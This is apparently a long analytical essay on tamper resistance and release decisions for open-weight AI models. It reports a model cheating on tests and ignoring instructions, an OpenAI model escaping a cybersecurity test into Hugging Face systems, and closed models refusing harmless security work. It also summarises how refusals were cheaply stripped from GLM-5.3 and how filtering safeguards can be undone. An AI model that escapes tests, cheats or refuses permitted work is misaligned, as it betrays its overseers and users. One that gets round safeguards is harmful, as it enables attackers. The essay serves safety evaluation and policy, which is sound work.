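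With TAR, the test was faulty and the safeguard itself was weak. If the developers had repeated their attacks, they would have learned earlier that the safeguard could fail, but it would have been just as easy to break.

A developer would want to be in the top left. TAR came closest in the experiments by Che and colleagues, but it lost most of its ability to hold a conversation. Casper and colleagues report that developers often claim resistance to thousands of examples of harmful fine-tuning or more, while the most resistance that outside attackers have confirmed is only several hundred steps. A developer might meet the standard for an attacker with a very small budget.

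The bottom left is empty partly because it is hard to know that a protection holds without a sound test, but it is easy to invent a case. Suppose a developer trains a small model only on recipes, then gives it a web browser and a set of hacking puzzles. The model copies the solutions from a website and scores 80%. The test is unsound because it measured the model's ability to find answers, yet nobody could turn the model into a competent hacker for a few hundred dollars. If the developer believed the score, it would withhold a harmless model.

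## August 2025 to October 2026: leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Refusal training, unlearning and the tamper-resistant training of 2024 all started with a model that had already learned the dangerous material, and fine-tuning usually brought the knowledge back. A developer can instead remove the material from the training data, so the model never learns it. If someone then strips out the model's refusals, it will try to answer but lack the knowledge to do so.

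A release decision depends on how much an attacker would have to supply. A hundred examples can restore a suppressed behaviour, because they only have to stop the model refusing. If the knowledge is missing, the attacker has to find the material and train the model until it learns the subject. Casper and colleagues see promise in leaving dangerous knowledge out because models pick up most of their core knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, and researchers have found it hard to remove afterwards. Halving the biology data had made no visible difference to gpt-oss, but OpenAI had not tried to remove the whole subject.

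### A filter in two stages

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text to see how long such a gap would last. The team came from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They focused on knowledge related to biological weapons and measured it with the biology questions from WMDP, the test used on TAR.

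The first stage of the filter searched for key terms, which a language model had drawn from 24,453 documents close to the subject. A document containing fewer than two of these terms stayed in the training data without further checks, which cleared about 92% of the pretraining documents. Searching for terms takes little computing power but can flag harmless documents, since a page about hospital hygiene may also mention pathogens. In the second stage, a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled documents therefore judged what the flagged documents were about. This stage took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the main model.

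The main models had 6.9 billion parameters. Each trained on 500 billion tokens of general text, then on 50 billion more with a larger share of instructional and specialised material. For the "strong" filter, the researchers skipped the second filtering stage and removed every document the first stage flagged, which was 8.42% of the general text and 9.36% of the final batch. The "weak" filter was the same for the general text, but used both filtering stages on the final batch and removed only 4.96% of it.

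Both versions were designed to remove too much rather than too little. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that unwanted text often sits inside otherwise harmless documents, so a filter that drops whole documents also loses good data. They filter individual tokens instead.

### What the filtered models withstood

O'Brien and colleagues first had to fix the test, because a model that always picked the longest answer would score 46% on the standard questions, against 25% for random guessing. They made one version without the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In another, they scored each possible answer separately, so the model never saw the options together. On this second version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

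Before any attack, circuit breaking looked about as good as filtering the training data. Circuit breaking is a safeguard added after training that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text. Che and colleagues tested it under the name representation rerouting. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles soon undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. The filtered models therefore passed the kind of test that TAR and RepNoise had failed.

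The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the dangerous subject, using 305 million tokens of text over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models substantially resisted this training throughout. This was a more than tenfold improvement over safeguards added after training, which had consistently failed within several hundred steps.

Filtering did not noticeably worsen the models' performance in unrelated subjects, common sense or reading comprehension. But the researchers left virology and medical genomics out of their tests of ordinary ability, because these subjects overlap with the removed material. The results therefore provide little evidence of what a virologist would lose by using a filtered model. The models were also weak for their size. The team stopped training once the unfiltered one passed 50% on the standard WMDP questions, and used the rest of its computing budget for filtering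 experiments.

The team also tried to go beyond filtering by rewriting the dangerous documents to contain false biology and adding them to the final batch of training text. They hoped that false information would be harder to correct than missing information. The attempt failed and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because text that only resembled biology helped them guess better.

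O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps a large obstacle, since anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They put more hope in the scarcity of good training material. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, even though their content is fairly harmless. A collection of truly dangerous material might be much harder to assemble, though the researchers admit nobody knows how good it would have to be.

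### Information supplied at run time

A filtered model can still use dangerous information included in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Circuit breaking largely prevented them from using it, and combining circuit breaking with filtering worked better than either safeguard alone. But no combination stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

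The researchers reply that a person who can find the right document could read it without the model's help. This is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a project that involves comparing a hundred papers and working out why an experiment failed. A capable model could help a great deal with that project without having memorised any of the papers. The researchers' argument probably gets weaker as models improve. Current models can take in a million tokens at once, enough for several long books.

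### Moonshot removes hacking data

In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI used filtering on a far larger model, with close to 3 trillion parameters. On the Kimi website, Moonshot describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a version of its earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the training done after pretraining. This included reinforcement learning in hundreds of subject areas.

According to Maier's (2026) summary in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training grew. The company traced this to security material in the general data for an intermediate training stage and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. Maier adds that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack, though security exercises come fairly close to that. For the open release, Moonshot removed the security data from both stages and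 kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot measured the effect on its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the program, its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81.0%. Kimi K3 scored 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The removal lowered the score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of the 57.2 points that Moonshot had added since K3.

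An attacker could recover much of that without retraining the model, by making more attempts. If all tasks were equally hard and attempts were independent, an 81% success rate in three attempts would become about 89% in four. As with gpt-oss, repeated attempts are not really independent, so reaching 89% would take more than one extra try.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company as aiming only to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a standard of marginal risk, which judges a release by the risk it adds to what is already available. The 9.5-point drop mattered by that standard because it took K3.1 Pro from above to below the 85.7% that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, an open model already available, scored on Moonshot's test. According to Maier, Moonshot also placed K3.1 Pro behind closed models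 that had been public for at least three months.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports an outside evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). On three new cyber ranges, K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June 2026. No open-weight model had reached that level before. Neither model completed the institute's hardest range. These results fit Moonshot's claim that K3.1 Pro did not push the overall frontier forward, but they also show that considerable hacking ability remained in the published weights.

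Moonshot's comparison was still worth publishing, since few developers report results with and without a safeguard. But the 81% applies only to the model as released. The marginal risk also depends on how K3.1 Pro scores after someone retrains it on security material, and neither Constantin nor Maier mentions such a score.

### Facts and skills

Filtering had a much larger effect in the biology experiment than in Moonshot's. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works better for precise knowledge found in a small share of the training documents than for general tendencies such as toxicity. They fine-tuned models that other researchers had trained on text filtered for toxic content, and these models did not consistently resist the fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones.

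They did not study practical skills such as hacking. It seems reasonable to infer that these are harder to filter out than specialised facts, because a model learns most of their parts from ordinary data. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read code, follow what a program does with memory, use tools and correct its own mistakes, all of which it learns from general programming data. But it can't work out the measured properties of a particular virus from a general biology textbook.

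Some evidence for this comes from protein models, which predict missing parts of protein sequences instead of missing words. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) left viral proteins out of the training data and trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Larger models were better at predicting the effects of mutations. As size increased, the filtered models improved 99% as much as unfiltered ones on non-viral proteins, and still improved 36% as much on viral proteins. At the two largest sizes, filtering also harmed predictions of viral fitness more than predictions of viral protein stability, probably because stability depends more on rules that all proteins share.

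The weak effect on K3.1 Pro may have a simpler cause, which is that the filtering began too late. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data from the start of training, while Moonshot, by Maier's account, filtered only the later stages. K3.1 Pro was built on K3, so it presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining. To tell the two explanations apart, a developer would have to train a strong coding model from scratch without security material.

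### The cost of putting knowledge back

Maiwald and colleagues also fine-tuned their filtered models on the missing viral proteins, which restored almost all of the lost performance. The table shows the computation and cost needed to match an unfiltered model at predicting viral sequences. An exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations, and the costs are based on the researchers' price of $4 per GPU-hour.

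| Model size (parameters) | Computing needed | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOPs | $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs | $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 exaFLOPs | $47 to $79 |

The rise in retraining compute is only partly reassuring, because each training step takes more compute in a larger model. Between the last two rows, the model grew 4.6-fold and the compute grew between 3-fold and 6-fold, so the amount of retraining data may not have grown. Across the whole range, Maiwald and colleagues find that larger models need more retraining data, but Rathi and Radford's results on a different kind of model suggested the opposite.

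Scarcity of data offered little protection here because the missing sequences came from a standard protein database. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one full fine-tuning run in the biology experiment by O'Brien and colleagues cost about $50, assuming the attacker already has suitable text. If that is right, the tenfold improvement over earlier safeguards raised the computing cost from almost nothing to about $50, and the main obstacle was getting suitable text.

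Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make filtered knowledge more expensive to restore by combining filtering with active suppression. At intervals during pretraining, they adjusted the weights to make the model worse at the unwanted subject. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. With a model of 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text to match an unfiltered model as they needed when filtering was used alone. This would be a big improvement if it held for larger models and dangerous subjects, but an attack that had cost $50 would still cost only about $1,000 after a 20-fold increase.

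A more basic objection came in October 2026. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, argue that even a complete absence of information does not guarantee slow relearning. Let τ(θ) be the number of fine-tuning updates an attacker needs to reach a chosen skill from weights θ, and let I be a measure of the information about the dangerous material in those weights. A guarantee based on information alone would be a number B(I) with

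B(I) ≤ τ(θ) for all weights θ with the same I.

But a model's weights can be rewritten so that every output, and so I, stays the same while fine-tuning becomes faster or slower. B(I) therefore cannot exceed τ for the fastest version. Rosati and colleagues constructed an artificial case in which I is zero and the model learns the skill in a single update. Harmless training may already have taught a model nearly everything the skill requires.

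They tried this on the models O'Brien and colleagues had published. The rewriting takes little compute and needs no extra data or training. They then fine-tuned each version on biology questions for 293 updates and averaged three runs.

| Model | Updates to reach 60% on the training questions | Final score on those questions | Final score on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
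| Filtered | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rosati and colleagues conclude that the reported tamper resistance results are "simply artifacts" of how the weights were written down, which is a stronger claim than the table supports. The rewritten filtered model matched the unfiltered one on questions it had trained on, where memorising is enough, but was still 6 points behind on new ones. With only three runs, this gap could be chance or a real remnant of the filtering. The attack was also far shorter than the 10,000 steps in the original experiment. Elsewhere in the paper they limit the conclusion to these runs and this budget, which is fair. They show that a developer can't assume a model will resist tampering just because the data was left out of training, and that an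 attack that starts from the weights exactly as published may be too weak. The extra resistance in DETER also needs to be tested with rewritten weights.

### A moving target

Even an accurate measurement of tamper resistance goes out of date, because computing gets cheaper and training methods improve while the published weights stay the same. Stripping the refusals from a large Llama model, for example, became far cheaper between 2023 and 2024. Teaching a model new facts takes more work than removing refusals, but the same trends make it easier. AI agents that can do the engineering also reduce the skill an attacker needs.

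Suppose the cost of retraining falls by a factor r each year, and a developer wants to keep it above an attacker's budget B for t years. The cost on the day of release must then be at least

B × r^t.

For the cost of undoing the safeguard to stay above $10,000 for three years, it would have to be about $27,000 today if r is 1.4, and $640,000 if r is 4. These rates are only illustrations, but restoring the largest protein model cost at most $79, far below both figures. Nobody will pay more to repair a filtered model than to train an equivalent one, so the cost of training limits how much protection filtering can give, and that cost is also falling.

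This is a good argument against treating filtering as permanent protection. Filtering can still be useful, because a delay of a year or two can give others time to fix software or improve the screening of DNA orders. The delay helps only if they use that time, and it ends early if another developer publishes an equally capable model without filtering its training data.

### What a developer would have to test

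In the notation used earlier, W(M, b) is the most dangerous capability that someone with budget b can get out of model M. The protection that filtering provides against this attacker is

W(unfiltered model, b) − W(filtered model, b).

Moonshot measured this difference at a budget of zero as 9.5 points. For the protein models, the difference was close to zero once the attacker had $80 and the right sequences. A developer that wants to count filtering as protection has to measure the difference, or at least W for the filtered model, at the budget of the attackers it worries about.

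The developer is well placed to do this because it already has the ideal material for the attack, the documents its own filter removed. It should retrain the filtered model on them several times, try rewritten versions of the weights, and report the worst result. It should then give the retrained model relevant papers and a search tool, since that combination defeated every safeguard O'Brien and colleagues tried.

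The developer should test hacking with complete tasks rather than questions about security, because a model may lose a subject's vocabulary but keep the skill. It should also report results for each part of a subject, because an average can hide differences. In the largest protein model that Maiwald and colleagues tested for mutation effects, most of the damage was to performance on one family, the retroviruses, while performance on the family that includes influenza hardly changed.

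Finally, the developer needs to estimate how hard it would be for an outsider to collect the missing data. For protein sequences or published software flaws, it should assume an attacker can get them. Unpublished laboratory know-how may be hard to collect, but the developer would need evidence from specialists in the field, because a fine-tuning experiment that starts with the data can't measure that difficulty.

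## Three open-weight releases of 2026 and what their tests established

Between June and August 2026, the Chinese developer Z.ai published two large open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and the American company Thinking Machines published Inkling. Some testers examined these models as released, while others examined modified copies. The tests also differed in whether they measured what a model could do or whether it would comply with requests. These differences explain part of the dispute that followed over whether Z.ai should have published GLM-5.3.

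### GLM-5.2 and the tasks it did not refuse

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it over the following three weeks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) calls it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release. It was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model Anthropic had released four months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and a DeepSeek model four to seven months behind closed models. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

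According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), the model also cost roughly half as much to run as Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which it rivalled at carrying out long tasks with tools.

SaferAI, a non-profit, gave GLM-5.2 offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks that have both peaceful and harmful uses. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and refused none of the tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it.

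GLM-5.2's compliance rate was 100%, so its score reflected its ability, and SaferAI had no refusals to train away first. In the invented example at the start, a low compliance rate hid the model's ability. Opus 4.7's refusals made its skill harder to measure, so the hacking comparison between it and GLM-5.2 is incomplete. The British estimate of four to seven months still suggests that SaferAI's conclusion was about right. Both findings are lower bounds on what the weights make possible, because an attacker could train GLM-5.2 further.

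CAISI called the model's performance on safeguards and security "mixed". Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 and, according to The Next Web, did not answer questions from the news site TechCrunch.

### Inkling, judged against the models already available

Thinking Machines released Inkling on 15 July under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. The model has 975 billion parameters and accepts text, images and audio. Two weeks later, the company explained how it had decided to publish the weights in terms of two questions.

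Thinking Machines bases how openly to release a model on whether the model is safe and whether the ecosystem is ready. To judge safety, a developer finds out which harmful tasks the model can complete, how easily people can get hold of it, and what happens if someone removes its guardrails. Readiness depends on whether organisations can fix their software early and catch attacks in progress, and whether researchers have built defensive tools. These defences improve when defenders can work with capable models, but widening access also lets in more people who might misuse them. Thinking Machines therefore proposes widening access in steps, such as monitored hosted access, hosted fine-tuning or access for vetted defenders, and choosing at each step the most open option that the evidence supports.

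It tested Inkling and a smaller version in three ways:

- Its own staff tested the models' knowledge of weapons and hacking and their ability to apply it, their response to requests for harmful content, and their handling of harmful prompts paired with harmless lookalikes. The last set covered 17 languages and all three kinds of input.
- Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for dangerous skills in weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage.
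- A fine-tuning study tried to bring out the worst that someone could make of the models, much as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss.

The fine-tuning study, the only one that examined modified weights, is the hardest to judge. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes "refusal-suppressed variants" for estimating hidden ability in weapons and hacking, but gives no scores for them and no budget for the attacker. It reports only the conclusion that Inkling would not add material risk beyond what other open-weight models already posed. OpenAI had published scores for its retrained gpt-oss, which it had taught new skills after removing its refusals. If the Inkling variants only lacked refusals, testing them would show what the model could already do but not what a well-funded group could add.

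The card does give scores for the model as shipped, and the table shows some of them. FORTRESS pairs seriously harmful requests, written to get around refusals, with harmless requests on similar subjects. StrongREJECT consists of openly harmful requests. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Model | FORTRESS, harmful requests | FORTRESS, harmless requests | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
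| Inkling (open) | 78.0% | 95.9% | 98.6% |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 71.3% | 90.0% | 98.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | 36.0% | 98.5% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | 82.4% | 98.1% | 98.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 (closed) | 96.0% | 55.1% | 98.7% |

All nine models in the card scored between 98.0% and 99.8% on StrongREJECT, so the test hardly distinguishes between them. GLM-5.2 scored 98.5%, almost the same as Claude Fable 5, yet it refused none of SaferAI's tasks. Both results can be correct, because a technical hacking task looks much like a security engineer's ordinary work, and a model can learn to refuse crude requests without learning to refuse such tasks. But a developer could have truthfully quoted the 98.5% as evidence that GLM-5.2 was safe.

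The case for releasing Inkling is mostly that it is weaker than its rivals. The card compares it with GLM-5.2 on ten tests of reasoning, coding and work with tools, and GLM-5.2 scored higher on all ten. So Inkling plausibly added little for someone who could already download GLM-5.2. Thinking Machines acknowledged that this was not quite enough, since a model can be no more skilled than its rivals and still be easier to misuse. It therefore considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and audio made misuse easier. A model that can look at a photograph of a failed experiment might help a novice in ways that a written test doesn't measure.

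Inkling's size limits who can run it. Even the compressed version needs at least 600 gigabytes of GPU memory, far more than an ordinary computer has, though outside companies rent out access to the model.

The second question, about the ecosystem, mattered less to this decision than its place in the argument suggests. If a model adds nothing to what people can already download, publishing it doesn't change what defenders face, whether or not they are ready. Their readiness matters when a model is ahead of the others. Z.ai announced such a model two weeks after Thinking Machines published its explanation.

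### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

On 14 August Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had trained the model on these tasks in controlled environments. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, beating Claude Fable 5. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) adds that Z.ai reported finding 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old. Z.ai rated 1,097 of the flaws medium to high severity.

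Z.ai first let selected security partners try the model in controlled environments. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* describes a "trusted access" programme on the hosted service, which limited the most sensitive functions to those partners and to verified users. Z.ai then published the weights under the permissive MIT licence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* calls these access limits temporary guardrails, in contrast to OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

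A researcher at Concordia AI, which later wrote a risk framework with Z.ai, believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying the weights. According to the same report, *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks.

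Of these, only the training to reject malicious tasks comes with the downloaded weights, and researchers had been removing that kind of safeguard cheaply since 2023. The delay could still be useful, because partners could find and fix flaws in their own software, and Z.ai could have cancelled the release if the partners had reported something alarming. But two weeks of strengthening the hosted service would not make the published weights any safer.

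### What outsiders found in the published model

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, calling it the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity to date. CAISI also placed it about four months behind the best American models, according to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), an article on a web-hosting company's blog. Twelve days later Anthropic published its own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which compared the model with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish without help, and had given access only to selected defenders.

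Anthropic measured ability first. On ExploitBench, which uses known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56. These are success rates of 12.2% and 13.7%. If each attempt is an independent trial, the difference of 1.5 points has a standard error of

√(2 × 0.129 × 0.871 / 410) ≈ 0.023,

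or 2.3 points, so it could easily be chance. If several attempts were aimed at the same flaw, the uncertainty is larger still. The two models were about equal on this test.

In a second test, on 100 tasks drawn from Anthropic's internal collection, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of attempts, Mythos Preview in 6%, and GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, in none, according to Blanco. GLM-5.3 also found several previously unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer. This took a day and less than an hour of a human expert's attention. Anthropic says it reported the flaws to the browser's maker.

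Measured against existing open models, these results show a real increase in marginal risk. An attacker who could previously download only GLM-5.2 went from no successes on the internal test to a few per hundred attempts. The tests of Inkling suggested no comparable increase. Mythos Preview was already slightly better, but Anthropic had not made it available to the public, so it should not count as an alternative.

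Anthropic then tested the safeguards. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Two techniques left the weights unchanged and worked 64% and 92% of the time. The team reached 100% by using a copy of the model whose refusals it had removed. Removing them took about 2,200 GPU hours, or $4,400, on the first attempt. On three standard tests, the refusal rate fell from more than 90% to 3%, 2% and 12%, and the model lost hardly any ability. Other developers published similar copies within days of the release, so an attacker could use one without spending the $4,400.

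The 64% to 100% figures are compliance rates, while the 50 out of 410 result measures ability. The simulation that produced the compliance rates ran no code, as Blanco points out, so it measured whether the model agreed to help, not whether an attack would have worked.

None of the techniques worked against Claude models with their safeguards in place. This result fairly compares the obstacles a criminal would face, but it poorly compares how well the two companies trained their models to refuse, because nobody outside Anthropic can edit Claude's weights. Hosted models are not safe in general, either. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of prompts that reliably bypassed the safeguards of two other closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because these models are hosted, their developers can fix the weakness for every customer.

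### Anthropic's interest and the other testers

Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it stands to gain if governments or customers come to distrust open weights. It also designed the tests in which its own models did better. Lawfare, a national security publication, repeats a single unnamed source's claim that leading AI companies or their allies lobby the Trump administration every three to five months to ban open-weight models. The source is described as close to the administration. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, an opinion piece in favour of open models, accuses closed developers of trying to hamstring their competitors.

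This is a good reason to look for confirmation elsewhere, and there is plenty for the model's hacking ability. CAISI had reached much the same view before Anthropic published anything. In October the security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three of them at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. Japan's AI Safety Institute rated GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code at more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

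In tests separate from the three completed attacks, Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, describes it as reaching some correct answers by cheating. Because the cheating occurred in those separate tests, it is not a reason to dismiss the attacks, but it is a warning to honest users, including Z.ai's customers, who might give the model access to their own files.

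The safeguard figures have less outside support but are the easiest to check, because anyone can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the experiment. SaferAI's result for GLM-5.2 is consistent with them.

Z.ai also has commercial interests. By late June its shares had risen more than 2,000% from their January listing, and a model that finds thousands of flaws helps it promote itself. Before the release, Z.ai said publicly that it had added several layers of protection and needed two weeks to check them. It later acknowledged, in a framework written with Concordia AI, that malicious users can strip safety features out of an open-weight model. Anthropic had said something similar about GLM-5.3.

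### The value of a head start

Anthropic expected other developers to catch up with Mythos Preview, and its main argument was that defenders should have time to use the model before attackers had anything like it. The organisations with access found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues.

A restriction of this kind works only until someone else publishes an equivalent model. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, so the head start was a little under five months. CAISI's estimate of a four-month gap suggests that the next head start would be about as long.

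How much that is worth depends on how fast people fix software. Suppose defenders fix a constant share f of the remaining serious flaws each month. After t months, the share still open to attack is

(1 − f)^t.

| Flaws fixed per month | Left after two weeks | Left after five months |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 96% | 66% |
| 30% | 84% | 17% |

The rates are invented, but they show why two weeks is too short to accomplish much and why a five-month head start helps far less if repairs are slow. After a flaw is found, somebody has to write the correction, and every organisation that uses the software has to install it. A count of 10,000 flaws found doesn't measure how many had been fixed by the end of August on the computers that attackers could reach.

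Restricting access also has drawbacks, because the developer decides who counts as a defender and will probably choose large companies before small software projects or foreign hospitals. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, tells Hall that some providers offer special access to researchers who study defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get.

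The two sides are closer on giving defenders a head start than their rhetoric suggests. A developer can give one and still publish the weights later, as Z.ai did with its partners. They disagree about how long the head start should last and whether the published weights should still contain anything to slow down misuse. Another writer in Lawfare thinks it is hopeless to try to keep such models from criminals, and wants governments to spend less effort on guardrails and export bans and more on securing their own systems. If criminals will get the models anyway, defenders need the extra months even more.

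### Benefits claimed for open weights

The main practical argument for open weights is that defenders need models that won't refuse their requests. In July 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face wanted to analyse the malicious code, but commercial American models refused to work on some of it, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes a smaller case, in which both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused when a team asked them to check the security of its own software.

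Scores on the harmless half of FORTRESS partly support these anecdotes. Claude Fable 5, which handled the harmful requests best, scored only 55.1% on the harmless ones. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98.1%, so a hosted model doesn't have to refuse so many harmless requests. A host can also relax its filters for customers whose identity it has checked. The argument is strongest for defenders who can't get such access, or who can't send confidential evidence to another company's servers during an attack.

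GLM-5.2 worried SaferAI because it helps with every offensive task, but that was also part of why it was useful to Hugging Face. Such a model will also help an investigator analyze an intruder's code. No test of the weights can separate the two uses, because they differ in who is asking and why.

Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that a system that has stopped one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated. In an exchange reported by The Next Web, he argues that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, which a hospital can't do. Both may be right about different defenders, because most hospitals lack the engineers Hugging Face has, who can set up a large language model during an emergency. Delangue's argument works for those hospitals only if someone else builds the defence into products they already use. Companies have begun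 to do this. Cisco, for example, released open-weight models that search code for flaws.

Tse and colleagues list further benefits of open weights. Outsiders can check a developer's claims about its model, red teams can practise with the tools real attackers would use, and researchers can study a model's internal workings. Most of what is publicly known about how safeguards fail comes from such work. Tse and colleagues add that open weights make it cheaper for new companies to compete and give more countries a say in how people develop and use AI. Many developers evidently want open-weight models, as Hall cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, were Chinese-built open-weight models in August 2026.

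The argument about concentration of power is the hardest to weigh against the risk of misuse. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, questions whether a few companies should hold the most powerful systems. This would still be a concern if closed models were perfectly secure, and a test of hacking skill cannot measure it. Stoica also doubts that restrictions on American developers would keep similar models from malicious users elsewhere. This argument about marginal risk applies better to a single developer than to all of them together, because if every developer assumes that someone else will soon publish a similar model, none has a reason to wait.

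These benefits don't require publishing every model as soon as it is ready. Research, competition and local use would still benefit if a model came out some months later, though people who need it during those months would lose out. Timing matters more for defenders, because a model far behind the attackers' tools is little help to them.

### The absence of known attacks

In early October Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued that the fears about GLM-5.3 were turning out to be wrong. The weights had been public for more than a month, and there was little public evidence that much had changed. He also suggested that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. He thought attacks would have increased, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden break.

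*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) collects earlier predictions of harm. In April the podcast host Rob Wiblin said that Mythos Preview in the hands of criminals or hostile states "would be an actual disaster". Anthropic wrote that the fallout from such capabilities spreading "could be severe". A quiet September is evidence against an immediate and obvious catastrophe, and anyone who predicted such a catastrophe should take it into account.

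It is much weaker evidence about anything less dramatic. Let λ be the average number of serious attacks per month that happen because of the model, d the share of them that investigators publicly trace to it, and t the number of months since the release. If the attacks are independent, the chance of hearing about none is

e^(−λdt).

This falls to 5% when λdt is about 3, so a period without known attacks is unlikely if the rate is higher than 3 / (dt). About 1.3 months had passed when Lambert first wrote.

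| Share of attacks publicly traced to the model | Highest monthly rate consistent with no known attacks |
|---|---|
| 100% | about 2 |
| 20% | about 12 |
| 5% | about 46 |
| 1% | about 231 |

The share is probably low. A victim sees the damage and perhaps the attacker's code, but not which model was used to help write it. Tse and colleagues note that the developer can't trace a particular misuse to its source either. Attacks also take time to prepare, and victims may discover them months later or not disclose them.

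The same difficulty affects another of Lambert's points, that most publicly recorded attacks involving AI used closed models. A company that hosts its model can find misuse in its logs and publish a report, as Anthropic and other American developers have done. Nobody has such logs for a downloaded model. The public record would therefore show more misuse of closed models even if criminals used open models just as often.

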